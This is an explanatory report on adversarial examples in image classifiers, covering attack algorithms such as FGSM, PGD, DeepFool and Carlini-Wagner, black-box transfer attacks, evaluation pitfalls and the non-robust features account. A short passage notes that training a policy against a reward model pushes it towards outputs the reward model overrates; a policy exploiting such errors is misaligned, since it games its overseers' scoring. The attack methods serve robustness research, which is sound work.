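# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: how training data leaves blind spots, how attackers find them, and what this implies for learned reward models

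## What an adversarial example is and how image classifiers are trained

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer, although a person would still judge it correctly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the common example of a panda photograph. An image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, labels the photograph "panda". Someone then alters the pixels so slightly that a person can't see the difference, but the classifier gives the altered version a different label.

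The effect matters for security because people have reasons to fool spam filters, malware detectors and filters for explicit images. It also matters where nobody is attacking. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion cases from one that never fails, but a deliberate search for failures can. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure in the first system.

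### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to scale the values to the range 0 to 1. Together the numbers form a vector x, which is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A small change to the picture moves the point a short distance.

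Three datasets recur in this research. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The most common version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and over a million training photographs from the web. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), describes the annual competition that used this version.

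These classifiers are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, written θ. For each input, the network computes one score per class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the usual notation, in which these raw scores are called logits. A function called softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the highest number becomes the label. The network always picks a class from its list, so a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no giraffe class, will label a photograph of a giraffe as a deer, a horse, or perhaps a truck.

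The loss measures how wrong the network is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training repeats the same step many times. Each step takes a batch of labelled images, computes the gradient and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

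Developers use calculus to adjust the parameters so that the loss on a fixed set of pictures falls. An attacker can use the same calculus to adjust the pixels of a picture so that the loss rises, leaving the parameters unchanged. Most attack algorithms are refinements of this idea.

### What the average leaves out

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal of ordinary training as finding the θ that minimises the expected loss

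E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ L(θ, x, y) ],

where y is the correct label and D is the training distribution, meaning the range of inputs, and their frequencies, from which the training examples came. Nobody can compute an average over all of D, so training minimises the average over the n examples in hand:

(1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

This procedure, empirical risk minimisation, has been very good at producing classifiers that also do well on new images from D, but Mądry and colleagues observe that it often produces classifiers that an attacker can fool.

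The training loss is an average over the training images, so it doesn't measure how a network labels any other image. Two networks can have the same training loss and label almost all other images differently. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, while the number of possible images of that size is 256 to the power 3,072, which has about 7,400 digits. Nearly all of those images look like static, and a developer may not care what label they get. But they also include every slightly altered version of every photograph of that size, and the training loss doesn't cover those either. A network that labels them correctly does so because it generalises well from its training images.

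Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper with a later online date), argued that minimising average risk leaves a classifier's score relatively unconstrained in regions where data are scarce. A finite training set makes this worse because it contains so little evidence about those regions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they look convincing on natural data but are exposed as a sham at improbable points.

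A test set does not solve this problem, because the labelled images that developers hold back normally come from the same distribution as the training images, or a close imitation of it, and can have gaps of their own. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that 34 of the 50 images used to check performance on "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires, and that all the images for "canoe" show kayaks. A classifier that recognised only that building would still get about two thirds of the planetarium images right. In this report, a blind spot is a set of inputs on which a model makes systematic errors that its ordinary test set does not reveal.

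### The formal definition

To make an adversarial example out of an existing image x, an attacker adds a perturbation δ, a vector with one entry for each pixel value. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, count δ as successful when

argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here f(x + δ)_c is the score of class c for the altered image. The left-hand condition means the class with the highest score is not the correct class y. The right-hand condition means the size of the change, measured by a stated norm, is within the perturbation budget ε. Papers differ on whether the classifier must have labelled the original image correctly.

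The budget is meant to ensure that a person would still label the image the same way. Without it, an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would be the correct label. The formula doesn't measure human judgement, so researchers choose ε small enough that they can safely assume the true label hasn't changed.

Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, each by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Croce and colleagues' benchmark, RobustBench, uses limits of 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ on ImageNet. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of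 about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. The L2 limit, however, allows an attacker to change a single value by half its range, which the L∞ limit rules out. A defence that works under one norm may therefore fail under the other.

An ordinary image file records pixel values in steps of 1/255. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. Yet Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is a single step.

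These norms don't fully capture human vision. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but can produce a large distance in either norm. Carlini and colleagues call norm budgets "highly limited" as a model of real threats. They still defend using them because, they argue, a classifier that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. The budgets are therefore much better for showing that a classifier is weak than for showing that it is safe.

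### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label the attacker chose in advance, which is harder. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, instead use "targeted" for an attack on particular samples, such as those of one user, whatever the resulting error.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs or works through a substitute model. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker knows something, since anyone who knows that a system sorts animals can guess what kind of pictures its developers trained it on. Researchers normally test defences against white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues justify this by Kerckhoffs'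 principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A model that resists attackers with full knowledge also resists those with less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard even for single-layer networks and impractical for large ones, so evaluators run attacks and count the images still labeled correctly. A better attack might cause more errors, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is.

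The last row of the RobustBench leaderboard lists a CIFAR-10 network with standard training. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, which is respectable, though some way below the 99.5% that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives as the best on that dataset. Its robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 is 0.0%, meaning that for essentially every image the network had labelled correctly, the attack found a change within that budget that made the network label it incorrectly.

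### How researchers found them

Biggio and Roli trace the idea of adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. They showed that a few well-chosen changes to a message's wording could get it past a linear classifier, which adds up weighted evidence from each word, while leaving the message readable.

Biggio and colleagues extended the attack to non-linear classifiers by following the gradient. Their main test was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted how often certain keywords occurred in each file. Removing content could break a file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who had no access to the detector and trained a substitute on just 100 files did only slightly worse. The plain gradient method worked less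 well against neural networks, because their scores were nearly flat over large regions and gave the search no slope to follow. The attack improved once the search also favoured files resembling legitimate ones. The changes did not have to be hidden from humans, since a malicious file only has to keep working.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, in L2 distance, that makes the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They expected a good classifier to be stable under tiny changes, because these do not turn one object into another, but two results surprised them.

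"Intriguing properties of neural networks" showed that very small changes to an image could cause a misclassification. On every network studied, from small digit classifiers to AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, every sample tried could be turned into a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. Random noise was far less harmful. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left MNIST digits hardly readable, but about half still got the right label. Adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel brought accuracy to zero, so the direction of the change evidently mattered much more than its size.

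The other surprise was that an adversarial example made against one model can also fool another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then altered test images to fool a network trained on one half and showed them to a network trained on the other. When the changes were just large enough to fool the first network, the second misclassified only 5.9% of the images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same changes to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

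These small digit classifiers made some of the same mistakes even though they had no training images in common. This suggests that adversarial examples are not just accidents of a single training run. The networks did have the same task, broadly similar designs and training data from the same source.

### Where training data comes in

Training data can make a classifier vulnerable to attack in several ways. It can contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on new images but that people cannot see and a tiny change can reverse. It can contain accidental correlations, such as the grass that often appears behind cows, and a network may rely on the grass instead of the animal. It can also lack some cases altogether, so that no example constrains the network's output on them.

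Developers can also train a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, recomputing the examples as the model changes. This is called adversarial training.

Like image classifiers, reward models are trained on a finite sample of human judgements. A reward model scores outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, and developers use those scores to train another model, the policy. This training can expose the reward model's errors without an outside attacker, because it pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs whose scores are too high.

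## How attackers compute a small change that flips the label

A linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows why a small change in the right direction affects the output more than a larger random change, and how an attacker can find that direction.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier with two classes multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and picks a class according to whether the total is positive or negative. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out what happens to this score when an attacker adds a change δ to the image:

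w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ.

The attacker controls only the last term, which is the sum of wᵢδᵢ over all the pixel values. Suppose no value may change by more than ε. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every product is then ε|wᵢ|, and the score rises by

ε × Σ|wᵢ| = εmn,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount. The L∞ size of the change is ε however many inputs there are, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

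A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. Suppose a linear classifier's weights are all 0.01 in size with mixed signs, and the attacker can change each input by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314. Changing every input by that amount in the direction that favours the wrong label shifts the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96, which is enough to flip the label of an image with a score of 0.9 on the correct side of zero. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the contributions cancel out, and the typical shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. This is about 55 times smaller, even though the two changes are the same size in both L∞ and L2. The ratio grows with the number of inputs and is about 518 for a 299 by 299 colour image.

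This is also why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. The network still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Many networks use rectified linear units because they make training easier. These units pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so the network computes a function made of linear pieces. When the researchers moved an MNIST image steadily in an adversarial direction, the class scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. Carlini and Wagner tested 1,000 images each from MNIST and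 CIFAR-10 and similarly found that the target class's score rose almost linearly from the original image to the adversarial one.

Linearity alone doesn't explain adversarial examples, because the argument gives the size of the shift but not how far a typical image's score is from zero. Real differences between classes also add up over many pixels. If the two classes in the example above differed by 0.1 at every pixel value, in the direction of the weights, their scores would differ by about 3.1, and a shift of 0.96 could not move a typical image past the midpoint. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes this objection geometrically, arguing that linear behaviour is not sufficient because the boundary between the classes must also be tilted and lie close to the data. The linear argument doesn't explain why training would produce such a boundary.

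There is also evidence that some attacks don't follow the linear pattern. Mądry and colleagues found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient, which couldn't happen if the network were linear around the image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) adds that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The linear hypothesis is still useful for designing attacks, but it doesn't seem to fully explain why they work, and Goodfellow and colleagues accept that it doesn't account for all the mistakes that different networks share.

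### One step, then many

A deep network has no single list of weights for the attacker to match. It does have a gradient with respect to the pixels, which plays the same role for small changes around a given image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses it as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the slope of the loss for each pixel value.
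3. Raise each value by ε if its slope is positive, and lower it by ε if the slope is negative.

In symbols,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attacker then clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1. The attack needs only one gradient computation. For a two-class linear classifier, it is also the best possible attack within an L∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an ε of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large budget, but MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read the altered digits.

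FGSM is only an approximation on a deep network, because the slopes at the original image may no longer hold at the far end of the step. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that on some datasets, even a very large step size ε still failed to fool the network on some images. FGSM does especially badly when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. When Carlini and Wagner chose the target label at random on ImageNet, FGSM succeeded 2% of the time, while a version that took many small steps succeeded 99% of the time.

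Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard form of the many-step attack. It recomputes the gradient after each small step of size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the result to the nearest image within the budget. For an L∞ budget, projection clips each pixel value to its allowed range. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. After four upward steps the value reaches 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. A later step can move it down if the slope has changed sign.

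PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. The attacker can also restart it from several random points and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds. Restarting helps because each run only climbs to a nearby peak of the loss, and a different starting point may lead to a higher one.

Mądry and colleagues measured how much more steps and restarts strengthen an attack. On a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attacks, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, which takes one step, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. On their MNIST network, running a 40-step attack from 20 starting points instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

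Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, which the group took as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Restarts still help in practice. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) recommends them especially against models trained for robustness. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate on all four datasets.

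### Measuring the distance to a wrong answer

FGSM and PGD look for a failure within a budget that the attacker has fixed in advance. DeepFool instead estimates the smallest change that would alter the label, usually in L2 distance. For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w · x + b, the shortest route to the boundary runs straight along the weight vector, and the change is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂².

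The shortest route to the boundary has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. In the earlier example, ‖w‖₂ is about 0.55, so an image with a score of 0.9 is about 1.6 from the boundary. This route changes every pixel value by about 7.5/255, so a budget of 8/255 was just enough.

For a deep network, DeepFool treats the class scores as linear around the current image and computes the distance to the boundary with every other class. It then steps to the nearest of these boundaries. Because the scores are not actually linear, this step may fall short of the true boundary, so the algorithm repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthened the final change by 2% to make sure it crossed the boundary.

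On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's average change was 2.3% of the length of the image vector, compared with 12% for FGSM. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while Szegedy and colleagues' search took over 50 seconds to find changes of about the same size. The comparison with FGSM favors DeepFool because FGSM limits its changes in L∞, but the researchers measured them in L2. They also used a single ε for FGSM across the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, while DeepFool could make smaller changes to easier images.

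DeepFool accepts any wrong label, and it takes a greedy route that may not be the shortest. Carlini and Wagner designed an attack that finds smaller changes and can aim for a chosen label t. Its L2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

with

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit, or raw score, of class i. The first part of the objective penalises large changes. The second measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes, and it stops falling once the target is ahead by κ. With κ at 0, the search looks for a change that only just succeeds. A higher κ produces a more confident mistake but usually requires a larger change.

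Szegedy and colleagues had also added a size penalty to a loss, but their loss was cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and found that cross-entropy gave the worst results, with changes up to three times as large as the best. This is because a confident network gives the target class a probability close to zero, and near the original image this probability, unlike the logits, hardly responds to small changes. They measured a slope about half a million times steeper at the adversarial image than at the original. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, when the search should also be keeping the change small.

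The researchers use a binary search to find the smallest c that still produces the target label. They also write each altered pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), where w can be any number, so the value always lies between 0 and 1 and needs no clipping.

When any wrong label would do, the attack changed CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, and ImageNet images by 0.32, compared with 0.91. It was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, though it never took more than a few minutes per image. Its advantage was much smaller under the L∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, the simple many-step sign method found slightly smaller changes, averaging 0.0078 against the attack's 0.0092.

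### One change for most images

The attacks described so far compute a new change for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that a single change v can alter the labels of most images. Their algorithm starts with v at zero and goes through a set of images one at a time. If adding v already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that flips the label, adds this to v, and projects the result back to within the budget. It goes through the set repeatedly until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

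The researchers used 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and a budget of 10/255, which is two and a half times the 4/255 that RobustBench allows on ImageNet. They added each change to 50,000 validation images that the algorithm had not used. The table gives the share of images whose label changed, first on the network used to compute the change and then on the five others.

| Network used to compute the change | Labels changed on the same network | Labels changed on the other five |
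|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

These fooling rates count any change of label, including on images the network had already labelled wrongly, so they are not quite the same as error rates. They are still far higher than the rates for random noise. On CaffeNet, a universal change fooled the network on about 85% of images, while random changes with the same L2 norm fooled it on only 10%.

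The algorithm also needs few images. With only 500, fewer than one per ImageNet class, it found a change that altered GoogLeNet's labels on more than 30% of new images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest this works because the directions that lead to a wrong label are similar for many images. They collected such directions from a sample of images and computed the 100 directions that best summarised them. Even a random mixture of these 100 fooled the network on nearly 38% of other images.

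An attacker can compute a universal change once and then add it to any picture without running the network again. The change also works to some extent on networks the attacker has never seen.

### Attacks without the weights

A black-box attacker can train or download a substitute model for the same task, attack that, and submit the resulting images to the real target. This works only if the images transfer, meaning they also fool the target. Later sections discuss why they often do.

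Attackers can make an adversarial example more likely to transfer to another network by making the first network more confident in the wrong label than it needs to be to flip the label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples transferred more often as κ, the setting that controls this confidence, increased. Other methods average gradients over several steps, shift or resize the image during the attack, or use several substitute networks at once. All of these methods aim to avoid changes that work only because of a quirk in one network.

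*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared many ordinarily trained networks and found that ConvNeXt models made the best substitutes. These are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Transformers, which compare patches from across the image, were generally harder to fool with transferred images.

The other approach is to query the target repeatedly and learn from its outputs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO), an attack by Chen and colleagues that estimates the target's gradients from its outputs. It raises one pixel value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the scores. Doing this for every value of a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 queries for a single gradient, so later attacks try to use fewer. The Square attack, for example, tries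 random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without estimating gradients. Some attacks need only the final label, not the scores.

Researchers often tested these methods on undefended models. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 of them on models with adversarial training. The first comparison used two ResNet-50 ImageNet classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. On 5,000 images and with a budget of 4/255, three of the most advanced attacks, LGV, TREMBA and BASES, succeeded on 90%, 90% and 81% of images against the ordinary model. LGV relies on transfer, while TREMBA and BASES combine substitutes with queries. Against the adversarially trained model, these three attacks each succeeded on less than 4% of images. The best result among the 13 was about 16%, from Square, which uses no substitute.

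AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that use the model's weights, still succeeded against the second model on 43.8% of images. The black-box attacks had missed most of these failures.

The transfer and hybrid attacks had difficulty partly because all their substitutes had ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same effect on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images. Its accuracy fell only to 86.0% on images from an attack on an ordinarily trained copy, but to 64.2% on images from an attack on a second adversarially trained copy.

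Djilani and colleagues therefore repeated their attacks with robust substitutes. Against Swin-L, one of the most robust ImageNet models, the success rate of BASES rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Across the robust targets, success rates rose by an average of more than 6 percentage points. Against an undefended target, robust substitutes lowered the success rate by about 35 points on average. An attacker thus does best with a substitute trained similarly to the target, and the robust models that researchers publish make such substitutes easier to get.

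### The same attack in different code

Tests of a defence depend on software that runs these attacks, and this software varies widely. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately.

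To score the attacks, the researchers first recorded the smallest successful change that any attack had found for each image, and treated these records as the results of an imaginary best attack. They then plotted how the model's accuracy falls as the budget grows, once for the best attack and once for the attack they were scoring. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best one at every budget, and 0% if it finds no successful change within the range of budgets.

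Among L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, a version of Auto-PGD (APGD), which is PGD with automatic step sizes, scored highest at 97.6%. FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so even the best ones missed some small changes that others found.

Scores could differ just as much between implementations of the same attack. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the values, the original APGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in ART, a widely available library, scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of five random starts, compared with one in the original. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the tight limit on passes before the attack had tried smaller budgets. A user with more computing time might therefore see a smaller gap.

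The original code can perform worse than another library's version. For L∞ attacks on ImageNet, the original scored 39.1%, while the version in AdvLib scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change this ratio. The benchmark also revealed bugs, including some that made attacks crash.

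In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of the benchmark, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn that such differences can give developers a false sense of security. In the 2026 paper *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured the effect of the loss function alone. On one robustly trained CIFAR-100 network, APGD reduced accuracy to 44.1% with cross-entropy and 39.6% with DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR partway through reduced it to 39.0% in about the same time, while the reverse order reduced it only to 43.0%. A targeted version that tried several wrong labels reached 38.8%, but took nearly six times as long. Running only the cross-entropy attack would therefore have overstated this network's robust accuracy by at least five percentage points.

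## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The linear argument doesn't explain why training would put the boundary between two classes so close to ordinary images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Developers train classifiers to be as accurate as possible, so a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label. People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but training doesn't favour ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. If a tiny change to the pixels can reverse that texture, an attacker can use it to change the predicted label. On this account, the classifier has learned a real pattern in the data that people don't see.

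### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the training distribution. This means the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it still predicts the label after the worst change δ within the budget:

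E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even with γ = 0, which means an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

Suppose a classifier uses only two measurements of each image, one coarse and one fine. The coarse measurement averages 1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, while the fine one averages 0.1 and −0.1. Within each class, the measurements are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for the coarse one and 0.05 for the fine one. The fine measurement is small but consistent, so on its own it gives the right label for 98% of images, compared with 84% for the coarse one. The most accurate classifier uses both and gets 99% right, and it gives the fine measurement 40 times as much weight as the coarse one.

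If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.2, the usefulness of the coarse feature falls from 0.71 to 0.57, and that of the fine feature falls from 0.89 to −0.89. The combined classifier's accuracy drops to about 8%. A classifier that used only the coarse measurement would still get 79%, but its accuracy before the attack would be only 84%.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this problem with an L2 budget. They showed that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The classifier's measure is relative to how much the data normally vary in the direction of a change, while the budget's measure depends only on the size of the change in pixel values. Adversarial training blends the two measures, so the classifier relies less on directions in which the data hardly vary, even when those directions are useful.

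### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. For each training image, they chose a target class, used PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to make the network assign the image to that class, and relabelled the altered image to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "frog". The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

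In one version the researchers chose the targets at random, so the visible content of an image had almost nothing to do with its label. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so they labeled every cat "deer" and every dog "frog". This made the visible content misleading, because a network that learned what dogs look like would call every real dog a frog. They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish.

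| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test set | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test set |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the fixed-target version, the new network was trained without any correctly labelled dogs, yet it learned enough from the tiny changes to the images to recognise many real dogs.

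As a check, the researchers used an adversarially trained network to compute the changes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. An attack on a robust network doesn't insert the faint patterns, because that network doesn't respond to them. The new network instead learned to match the visible objects to their shifted labels.

### Changing the data but not the training

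Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training set. They started with an adversarially trained network, whose second-to-last layer holds the features it uses to choose a label. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random, adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same values in that layer as x, and gave the result x's label. Any other patterns from the random image would have no connection with that label. They then trained a new network on this "robust" data set, without attacks during training. For comparison, they built another data set by the same method from an ordinary network.

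| Training method and data (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, data from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, data from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

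The first three rows all use ordinary training, so the improvement in the third must come from the data. The third row's network is still far less robust than the network that supplied the features. Part of the gap arises because the new training images look different from real photographs. At the smaller budget, its robust accuracy was 62.49% on test images converted in the same way, but about 48% on normal ones.

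### Why the same change fools different networks

Shared features could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. For example, the two halves of MNIST that Szegedy and colleagues used would contain the same faint patterns. If two networks, each trained on one half, both learn to use a pattern, a change that reverses it will mislead both. Shared features could also explain universal perturbations, since one change might add the same misleading pattern to many images.

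Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five network designs on the fixed-target images, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. The designs that scored highest on normal test photographs after this training were also fooled most often by attacks transferred from the ResNet-50. Five designs is a small sample, but the explanation predicts this relationship.

### Objections to the experiments

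The network trained with random targets may have learned partly from visible features. Altering a picture of a dog to make a classifier label it "cat" might also make it very slightly more cat-like, in ways a person would recognise if the change were stronger. The visible content of the images in that set is otherwise unrelated to their labels, so even a slight connection could be enough for the network to learn from.

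Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested how much of this accuracy robust features could explain by training a linear classifier on the random-target images using only ten provably robust features. The classifier scored 23.5% on the normal CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result rather than the CIFAR-10 total of 63.3%. Compared with 63.3%, robust features could account for more than a third of the accuracy, and a deeper model might have found more. The same test on the fixed-target images gave 6.81%, which is below chance. The 43.7% accuracy from the fixed-target images is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from the random-target images, even though it is lower.

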